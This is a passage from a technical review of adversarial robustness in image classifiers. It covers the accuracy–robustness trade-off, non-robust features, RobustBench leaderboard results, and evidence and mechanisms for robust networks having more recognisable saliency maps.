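High accuracy by itself gives almost no protection against computed perturbations. The standard ResNet-50 on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 76.5% in the adversarial test, but its robust accuracy is 0.00% when an attack may change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8 steps, a standard network's accuracy also falls from 94.8% to zero.

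The same networks withstand a lot of random noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the contrast to the shape of the decision boundary, which is far from a typical photograph in most directions but very close in a few. To see how large the difference can be, suppose a linear score has $d$ inputs, each with a weight of size $w$, and every input shifts by $\varepsilon$. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{d}$. An attacker can choose the signs so that all the effects add up, which changes the score by $\varepsilon w d$. For a colour photograph with about 150,000 input values, the attacker's change is nearly 390 times as large as the typical random one.

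Among standard networks, the more accurate ones may be slightly easier to attack. For its 18 ImageNet classifiers, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* fitted the size of the perturbation that fooled a network, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as

$$\text{distance} = \big[4.3\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 8.5\big]\times 10^{-2}.$$

By this formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% shrinks the distance by about two thirds, from roughly 0.046 to 0.016. The study suggests that telling apart similar classes, such as dog breeds, requires a sensitivity to small differences that an attacker can exploit. The formula cannot hold in general, because it gives a negative distance for any accuracy above about 86%, a level that newer networks have passed. The networks in the fit also differ in architecture, so something other than accuracy may explain part of the trend.

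### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is almost pure noise with a slight lean towards the label:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1), \qquad i = 2, \dots, d+1.$$

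With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise but keeps their small bias toward the correct sign. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, so a classifier must use the weak features to exceed 95% clean accuracy.

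Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1. But for an example labelled +1, the attacker can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features look exactly like those of an ordinary example labelled −1. The accuracy of the classifier that averages them falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%.

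The theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

When $p = 0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary examples ($\delta = 0.01$) is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. If it is right on 96% of ordinary examples, the bound rises to 76%.

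The factor of 19 arises because some attacked examples of one class look identical to ordinary examples of the other. An attacked +1 example whose strong feature is correct has weak features that point to −1, so it looks just like an ordinary −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, and if that label is +1, it gets the attacked example right and the ordinary one wrong. These attacked examples make up 95% of the +1 class, while the ordinary ones make up 5% of the −1 class, so each percentage point of clean error can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this limit, with 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked examples.

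More training data would not help, because even a classifier that knows the probabilities exactly must use the weak features to minimize errors. The training objective does matter. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, standard training of one kind of linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both.

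The result assumes that no strong feature is always right, and the bound stops ruling anything out as $p$ approaches 1. It also does not cover attacks smaller than $2\eta$. Tsipras and colleagues offer some experimental evidence that photographs resemble this problem. When they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, adding pixels that were only weakly related to the label raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. In deep networks, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it on the full datasets.

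### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such weak but useful features in real photographs. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, they chose another label at random, say "cat". They then computed a small perturbation that made a standard network predict "cat", and stored the altered picture with that label. To a person, most of the resulting photographs look mislabeled.

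A new network trained from scratch on this collection scored 63.3% on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The visible dogs and ships in its training pictures were unrelated to the labels, so it must have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations.

A second version of the experiment makes it less likely that the perturbations contained faint traces of the features people use, such as a cat's outline. Ilyas and colleagues always used the next class on the list instead of choosing the new label at random, so every dog image was given the label "frog". A network that relied on what dogs look like would then call every dog in the test set a frog, and would do worse than guessing. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the network scored 87.9% with random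 labels and 64.4% with next-class labels.

These patterns are the non-robust features described in the opening section. But some adversarial examples have a different cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled a network but from which a new network learned nothing useful about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features are enough for fairly high accuracy, but their experiment does not measure how much an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on them.

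### Whether the trade-off is forced

Even if standard networks use non-robust features, another classifier might be equally accurate without them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), where they measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in several common datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures with different labels are 0.21 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 8/255 (about 0.031).

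If all pictures of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. For two classes, with sets of pictures $X_+$ and $X_-$, it can use the score

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X_-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X_+)}{2r}$$

and predict the positive class whenever the score is above zero. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves a picture less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the other, so the label does not change. The score also changes only gradually as the picture changes. Yang and colleagues therefore blamed the observed trade-off on training methods, which either fail to produce such smooth scores or do so on the training pictures without carrying the benefit over to new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique against overfitting that switches off random units during training, improved the results.

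The proof needs the separation to hold for every picture that could occur, but the measurements cover only the pictures in a dataset. This difference matters in high dimensions. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, any two examples with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one weak feature, over thirty times the attack size of 0.06. The sample would look well separated, even though the trade-off has been proved for that problem. Separation in CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with a trade-off, although it removes one obvious reason to expect one.

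Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since perturbations of this size seldom change what a person sees in a photograph. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust network could match a person and still be less accurate than a standard network.

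### More data and larger networks

In practice, making a network robust now sacrifices much less accuracy than it once did. The RobustBench leaderboard tracks this progress using AutoAttack, which the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, describes as a combination of attacks with and without access to a network's internals. Because even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. One network's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when it was also tested on adversarial examples made for the network it was based on.

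The CIFAR-10 figures below are from April 2026 and the ImageNet figures from May 2026, though the newest entries date from 2024. The top CIFAR-10 entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and the top ImageNet entry from *MIMIR* (2023). *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one.

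| Dataset and attack limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | *MixedNUTS* | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | *MIMIR* | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | *MixedNUTS* | 81.48% | 58.50% |

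The best robust networks now come close to or exceed the clean accuracy of the standard networks in the table. They have an advantage in this comparison because they are much larger, and those for CIFAR-10 were trained on far more images. The best standard networks of any size label nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robustness still comes with some loss of clean accuracy.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits the recent records to additional images on CIFAR-10 and to larger networks on ImageNet. Entries that differ in only one respect support this. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) trained the same architecture with and without extra data, and the extra data raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three sizes of network with 100 million synthetic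 images. Clean accuracy rose only from 87.4% in the smallest network to 88.7% in the largest, but robust accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.1%. Clean and robust accuracy can therefore improve together among adversarially trained networks.

That falls short of premise 2, that higher accuracy makes a network more robust. Another CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.79%, slightly higher than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but a robust accuracy of only 0.26%. It would be impossible to tell from the clean accuracies alone which of the two would withstand an attack.

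Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. They used these formulas to choose a more efficient combination of the three, and trained their record network on 300 million synthetic images. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and that further large gains would require an impractical amount of computing.

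To interpret that limit, they showed people attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like their original class. In a blurry picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8 steps per colour value can sometimes make one animal look like another. The human study was small, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for this attack size. The best network is still about 16 points below the human estimate.

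## Evidence that robust networks have more recognisable explanations

Premise 3 begins with the claim that robust networks have explanations people can recognise. Researchers first found evidence for this by looking at gradients. Later studies measured how well saliency maps located an object and how much the maps changed when the settings were altered. The measurements support the claim for maps built from input gradients, but much less for other kinds of map.

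### Gradients that look like the object

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss as an image. For standard networks it looked like noise, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Adding the same function to every logit does not change the loss, so such a function cannot explain the difference.

Researchers call the gradient of a class score *perceptually aligned* when people can recognise features of the class in it. Repeatedly changing a picture in the direction of such a gradient should draw those features. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this idea to make pictures with an adversarially trained classifier, which had learned only to assign labels. To create a picture of a given class, they started from a random image with roughly the statistics of that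 class and took gradient steps that raised the class score. By maximising class scores, they also filled in missing parts of pictures, sharpened low-resolution ones and turned one kind of picture into another. With a standard network, such steps mostly make the starting picture grainier.

Both results came from adversarially trained networks, so the training method rather than robustness itself might have produced them. Adversarial training uses input gradients at every step, so it could change those gradients in a way that other methods of making networks robust do not.

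Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing. They trained their main ImageNet network on photographs with random noise added, without adversarial examples. Starting from an ordinary photograph, they searched within an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 for the picture that most raised the score of a chosen target class. A change of this size is easy to see: spread evenly over a photograph's roughly 150,000 colour values, it shifts each one by about a tenth of its range. The smoothed network's pictures took on features of the target class, as did those of an adversarially trained network, but a standard network's did not. With more smoothing noise, the pictures tended to show a single object rather than scattered fragments. Pictures generated from random starting images often lacked overall coherence;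 for example, one solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

Averaging may account for part of this result. A smoothed network's gradient is the average of the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, and a SmoothGrad map is the same kind of average for an ordinary network. For the smoothed network, though, this average is the true gradient, so it accurately measures the network's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

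Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite networks that were made robust by other methods and also have readable gradients. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports that *segmentation* networks, which label every pixel instead of the whole picture, also have readable gradients after adversarial training. The effect therefore seems fairly general. But most of this evidence is example pictures that the researchers judged by eye, so it is hard to say how large the effect is or how often it fails.

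A little adversarial training can be enough to make a network's gradients recognisable. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes networks with such gradients that were trained against only small perturbations. Their clean accuracy was close to that of standard networks, but they were not very robust.

Too much robustness can also make gradients less recognisable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used LPIPS, an automatic measure of how alike two images look, to compare each network's gradient with the direction that would make a picture more probable under the data distribution. For three methods of making networks robust, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. On a version of ImageNet with small pictures, excessively robust networks also lost accuracy. A recognisable gradient therefore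 suggests that a network has some robustness, but is a poor measure of how much.

Related evidence comes from privacy research on *model inversion attacks*, in which someone with access to a network tries to reconstruct recognisable pictures of the people in its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that the success of these attacks rose with adversarial robustness across many privacy defences and training methods. They suggest that a robust network's gradients contain more of the meaningful structure that an attacker needs. Their experiments measured how many reconstructed faces other classifiers could identify, but did not measure the gradients, so the evidence for this explanation comes from earlier work.

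### Pictures with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether gradients point to the right part of a picture by building pictures whose informative part they knew in advance. Each picture in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

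The standard networks' gradients still marked both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard network's gradient marks every place where a digit could appear, not only where it does, which they call *feature leakage*. To check this, they made a second dataset with the digit always on top, and the standard networks' gradients marked only the digit.

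In a smaller version of the problem, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, matching the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers therefore always gives the right label. The gradient of that sum is 1 at each of the first five positions and 0 at the rest, wherever the informative number is. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide standard network with one hidden layer can learn a solution like this, with equally large gradients at all the positions that could be informative, and the network they trained did so.

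Now suppose an attacker can change every number by 0.35. For an input labelled +1, lowering each of the first five numbers reduces their sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips the label. A classifier that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 would still label the input correctly, because the informative number is still 0.65 after the attack. Its gradient is zero wherever the input is zero, so the gradient marks only the informative position. The adversarially trained networks had gradients of this kind.

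The standard network's gradient correctly shows that a small change at any of the first five positions would change its score. But it does not show which position produced the label for this input, which is what most people want from an explanation. Adversarial training removed the sensitivity to the empty positions, so the gradient became a better guide to what contributed to the label. It is therefore safer to rely on Premise 1 for the robust networks in this experiment than for the standard ones.

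Shah and colleagues also tested real pictures, using four datasets that included CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. They ranked each picture's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two copies of each dataset. One copy kept only a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, and the other kept the same share of the lowest-ranked. They trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means the pixels with large gradients were more informative about the label.

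The difference was positive for robust networks on all four datasets, and training against larger perturbations increased it. For standard networks, it was positive on SVHN (images of house-number digits) and close to that of a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, it was negative when the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more useful ones. The results also held for gradients of the loss, which matters because logit gradients can be arbitrary.

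This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network relied on. The arrangement of the blanked pixels could also reveal the label. For example, if a robust network's gradient traces a ship, the remaining pixels form the outline of a ship whatever their colours. BlockMNIST is better evidence of what a network relies on, because blanking the uninformative block showed directly that the networks did not need it.

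### Twelve networks and nine explanation methods

Most of these comparisons used plain gradients. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) asked whether the advantage holds for other explanation methods. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet architectures. The attack in their robustness test allowed a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.

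| Architecture | Standard: clean accuracy | Standard: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: clean accuracy | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 0.18% | 39.83% | 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% | 0.08% | 50.94% | 31.23% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88% | 0.01% | 50.40% | 29.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 0.35% | 56.25% | 36.11% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.14% | 0.51% | 66.12% | 41.76% |

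Two more ResNet-50 networks were trained with AdvProp, which uses a mixture of original and attacked pictures. One was trained against a single-step attack and the other against a five-step attack.

The nine explanation methods fall into three families. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP are gradient-based. CAM and its successor, Grad-CAM, produce coarse maps. LIME, RISE, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation hide or blur parts of the picture and measure how the prediction changes.

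Nourelahi and colleagues scored the maps in four ways. Two of the scores were insertion and deletion. The other two use a box that a person drew around the object. The *pointing game* checks whether the brightest pixel of the map falls inside the box. *Weakly supervised localization* draws a second box around the bright part of the map and requires the overlap to be more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The researchers left out pictures whose object filled more than half the frame, because a plain blob could score well on those. On ImageNet as a whole, such a blob passes the localization test about 52% of the time.

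Robust networks did significantly better than standard networks on both box-based scores when the explanations came from gradient-based methods. The differences were not significant for the other two families of methods. Grad-CAM maps for the two kinds of network looked alike for most pictures.

This limits what we can conclude from the clean gradients. If standard networks based their predictions on the background and robust networks on the object, hiding parts of the picture should have revealed it. The results fit better with both kinds of network using roughly the same region but responding differently to tiny changes in single pixels. However, coarse maps might miss a real difference within the object, such as reliance on its outline rather than its texture.

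In all three families, robust networks scored better on deletion but standard networks scored better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this conflict to differences in confidence. On pictures that both versions labelled correctly, the standard ResNet-50 gave its predictions an average probability of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. Suppose each probability halves twice as pixels are removed. The average of the three values is then 0.52 for the standard network and 0.33 for the robust one, so the robust network scores better on deletion, where lower is better. Restoring the pixels in the same order gives the same averages, so the standard network scores better on insertion, where higher is better. These differences would appear even if the two networks' maps were equally good. Across the networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the deletion score. Comparisons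 of standard and robust networks that rely on these two scores are therefore suspect, even though the scores seem to measure faithfulness.

No network was best at everything. The AdvProp network trained with the single-step attack had the highest clean accuracy (77.31%), and the one trained with the five-step attack had the highest robust accuracy (73.55%). The adversarially trained ResNet-50 located objects better than either, on average across the explanation methods. More accurate networks did not generally locate objects better. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend the single-step AdvProp network as the best compromise because it combined high accuracy with good scores on three of the four measures.

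The robust accuracies of the AdvProp networks look too high. The five-step network apparently lost less than four points of accuracy under attack, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost twenty. The test attack took only seven steps, and a stronger one might well lower the figure. If the figure is right, it is some evidence against premise 3, because the network with twice the robust accuracy had the less accurate maps.

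### Maps that depend on the settings

A map that changes with an arbitrary setting is hard to trust, even if it is recognisable. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured this sensitivity for standard and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, using 1,735 photographs that all four networks labelled correctly. They first compared the gradients for each photograph before and after adding random noise. The rank correlation between the two was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the standard ones. The ratio is probably that large because the standard networks' gradients had almost no correlation left, so it is stronger evidence of their instability than of the robust networks' stability.

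Bansal and colleagues then varied the settings of the explanation methods on the same photographs. SmoothGrad maps of robust networks hardly changed when the number of noisy copies of each photograph rose from 50 to 800, while maps of standard networks changed more. Meaningful Perturbation searches step by step for a small region that, when blurred, removes the predicted class. Its maps were 1.4 times as similar for robust networks as for standard ones when the number of search steps varied, and 1.22 times as similar when the random seed varied.

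The advantage disappeared for methods that hide whole patches. LIME maps changed with the random seed for both kinds of network, and robust networks were not consistently steadier. The same was true of *sliding patch*, which moves a square across the picture and records how the prediction changes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network resistant to small changes in many pixels, but not to the removal of a whole region. Nourelahi and colleagues also found an advantage with gradient-based methods but none with LIME.

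They also found that some explanation methods make a standard network's map look more like a robust network's. The more noisy copies of the input SmoothGrad averaged for the standard ResNet-50, the more its map resembled the plain gradient of the robust ResNet-50, with similarity rising to as much as 1.4 times its original value. Guided backpropagation had a comparable effect, raising the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. Someone who saw only the cleaned-up map could easily mistake the standard network for the robust one, which fits Ross and Doshi-Velez's worry that smoothing might hide a weakness.

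A study of skin lesions shows that the training settings matter too. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish melanoma from two harmless conditions, using only 2,400 training pictures. The robust networks' gradient maps were usually sharper and mostly marked the lesion. For some melanomas they marked areas where the colour varied, a common sign of the disease. In other cases the maps were noisy, or highlighted hairs and dark regions.

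Networks that differed only in their random seed, which changed the order of the training examples, gave noticeably different maps for the same lesion. The maps also varied with the size of the perturbations used in training. In one case, a network trained against small perturbations marked mainly the hairs, while networks trained against larger ones marked the lesion. An $\ell_2$ limit between 3 and 5 often gave the clearest maps, and limits of 8 or more made them very noisy, but the best limit varied between pictures.

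Margeloiu and colleagues propose choosing the attack size separately for each image, which would be a risky way to explain diagnoses. Each attack size produces a different network, so a doctor who picked the clearest map each time would see explanations of several networks, selected because they matched expectations. A map that marks the hairs may also be more faithful than the clearest one. The researchers assessed all the maps by eye, so the study does not show how often the failures occur.

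### Stability relative to the output

Robust networks may not have steadier explanations by every measure. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training made their saliency maps sparser on all three datasets, and steadier when the researchers added noise to the images. But it worsened *relative output stability*, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's logits (lower is better).

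The third kind of network in their study combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The figures below are for plain gradients, and a higher Gini index means a sparser gradient map.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
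| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust network's explanation can shift even when its prediction stays the same and its logits barely move. Their measure may exaggerate the problem, because it divides the change in the explanation map by the change in the logits. For example, if noise changes a standard network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 5% and its logits by 0.1, the ratio is 0.5. The robust network scores worse even though its map is steadier, because adversarial training is meant to keep the output from moving. Their finding is therefore compatible with robust networks having steadier maps, and is a weaker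 objection to them than it first appears.

The same study found that adversarial training made the maps much sparser but not much more faithful. It measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and recording how far accuracy fell. For plain gradients, adversarial training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, left it at 0.13 on ImageNette and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST. Integrated gradients improved more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but not on Fashion-MNIST.

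Bhusal and colleagues also asked other people to judge the maps rather than relying on their own impression. They showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the gradient maps for 20 pictures, without saying which network each map came from. On a five-point scale, the students rated their trust in the classification at an average of 2.02 for standard networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with blurring. When they saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the version with blurring as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained version and 15% the standard one. But the students put more trust in the less accurate networks, since adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST.

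## Why robustness changes input gradients

Adversarial training minimises only the loss on perturbed pictures, so it isn't obvious why it should make a network's input gradients easier to recognise. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, based on the distance to the decision boundary, the shape of the set of real pictures, the norm that limits the attack, the size of the region a network assigns to each class, and the way a layer represents its features.

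Premise 3 holds in general if every network that resists attack must have recognisable gradients. If robustness produces such gradients only with certain training attacks or datasets, the premise holds only under those conditions.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started with a classifier for which the link is exact. It computes the inner product $\langle x, z\rangle$ of a picture $x$ and a fixed list of weights $z$, then predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of this score is $z$ for every picture. To flip the label with the smallest possible change, an attacker moves the picture along $z$ until the score reaches zero. Each unit of distance changes the score by $\|z\|$, so the distance to the boundary is

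$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the picture and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression, with the gradient in place of $z$, the *alignment* of the picture and the gradient. For this classifier, alignment and distance are the same number.

Take a picture with two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$, whose length is 5. (The brightnesses exceed 1 only to keep the numbers round.)

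| Weights z | Inner product with x | Length of z | Distance to the boundary, and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (4, −2) | 4 | 4.47 | 0.89 |

With the weights (3, 4), the gradient is a copy of the picture. No other weights can put the boundary farther from the picture, because a change of length 5 can turn the picture black, and a black picture always has a score of zero. With the weights (4, −2), the gradient is at about 80 degrees to the picture and looks nothing like it, and a small change flips the label.

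Most classifiers also add a constant $b$ to the score, which makes distance and alignment differ. The distance becomes $|\langle x,z\rangle + b|/\|z\|$, which is at most the alignment plus $|b|/\|z\|$. In the three-pixel cat classifier, the constant is −1. The cat picture's alignment is 1.4/√21, or about 0.31, but its distance from the boundary is only about 0.09, because the constant reduces the score from 1.4 to 0.4.

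Deep networks have such constants, called biases, in every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of every pixel would double every logit, and the distance to the boundary, as estimated from a linear approximation of the network, would again equal an alignment. With biases, Etmann and colleagues proved only an upper bound on that estimate:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\|\,\big\|\bar g^{\dagger} - \bar g\big\| + \frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\|g^{\dagger}\|}.$$

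Here $\alpha(x)$ is the alignment of the picture with $g$, the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The vector $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the difference between that logit and the nearest rival class's logit, and a bar marks a vector scaled to length 1. The middle term therefore grows with the angle between the two gradients. In the last term, $\beta^{\dagger}$ is the part of the logit difference that comes from the biases. If the middle and last terms are both small, a picture can be far from the boundary only if its alignment is large, but if either term is large, a robust network can satisfy the bound even when its gradients look nothing like the picture.

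The bound has a middle term because $\alpha$ uses the gradient of a single logit, which can change without changing the predictions. Measuring alignment with $g^{\dagger}$ avoids this problem and removes the term.

To test the link, Etmann and colleagues varied the strength of an input-gradient penalty while training 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven strengths. They then attacked 1,000 pictures per network. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary had a larger median alignment. Alignment grew faster than distance on ImageNet but levelled off on MNIST.

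Etmann and colleagues attribute the contrast to the biases. On ImageNet, as the penalty became stronger, the size of the inner product of the picture and $g^{\dagger}$ rose from about 40% to almost 100% of the difference between the two logits, so the network was becoming more like the simple classifier without a constant. On MNIST, this percentage stayed near 100% until the median distance reached about 2.4 and then fell below half, at about the point where alignment stopped rising.

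The link is much weaker for individual photographs. Within a single MNIST network, pictures further from the boundary had clearly higher alignment, but within a single ImageNet network there was no visible correlation. The median could still rise on ImageNet because alignment ignores the sign of the inner product between the photograph and the gradient, which was negative about as often as it was positive. A higher median therefore meant that the inner products were more spread out in both directions, not that the gradients increasingly pointed towards the photographs. On ImageNet, then, this account describes a tendency of whole networks, and a single saliency map does not show how secure that prediction is.

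Alignment is also an imperfect measure of what people recognise. A gradient that copied a whole photograph of a dog on grass would have the highest possible alignment, although a map of the dog alone would be a better explanation. Black pixels add nothing to the inner product, so marking the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 does not increase a gradient's alignment. Alignment also depends on how the pictures are encoded, for example on which brightness counts as zero. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge the problems with black pixels and encoding, and point out that they tested only one way of making networks robust.

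### Insensitivity to unrealistic changes

The *data manifold* is the set of pictures that could occur in the data, and it extends in far fewer directions than there are pixels. A photograph of a dog can change realistically in pose, lighting or colour, but most random changes to its pixels produce unrealistic speckle. The directions that lead from a photograph to other realistic pictures form the *tangent space* at that photograph, and every direction perpendicular to this space leads off the manifold.

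Suppose pictures have two pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are equal in all the data. The realistic pictures then form a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). One network computes the score $2x_1$ and another computes $x_1 + x_2$. They give every realistic picture the same score, so they have the same accuracy and loss. But the gradient of the first score is (2, 0), which points partly off the diagonal, while the gradient of the second is (1, 1), which lies along it. The unrealistic change (−0.1, +0.1) lowers the first score by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged.

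Standard training has no reason to prefer either network. An input-gradient penalty does, because the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 and 2. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposes that robust training makes the same choice in deep networks. Any gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2.$$

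The network can't tell realistic pictures apart without the part of the gradient along the manifold. The other part doesn't improve its accuracy, so training can shrink it with little or no loss.

The study proves that insensitivity off the manifold and gradients along the manifold are the same property, provided the noise is small. If every pixel receives independent random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the mean square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

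$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

which is exactly the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. It is one half for the first two-pixel network and zero for the second.

Because this is a share, it does not measure how robust a network is. If the second network changes its label when $x_1 + x_2$ crosses 1, the picture (0.51, 0.51) is very close to the boundary even though the gradient lies entirely along the manifold. This may be one reason a recognisable gradient is a poor measure of robustness.

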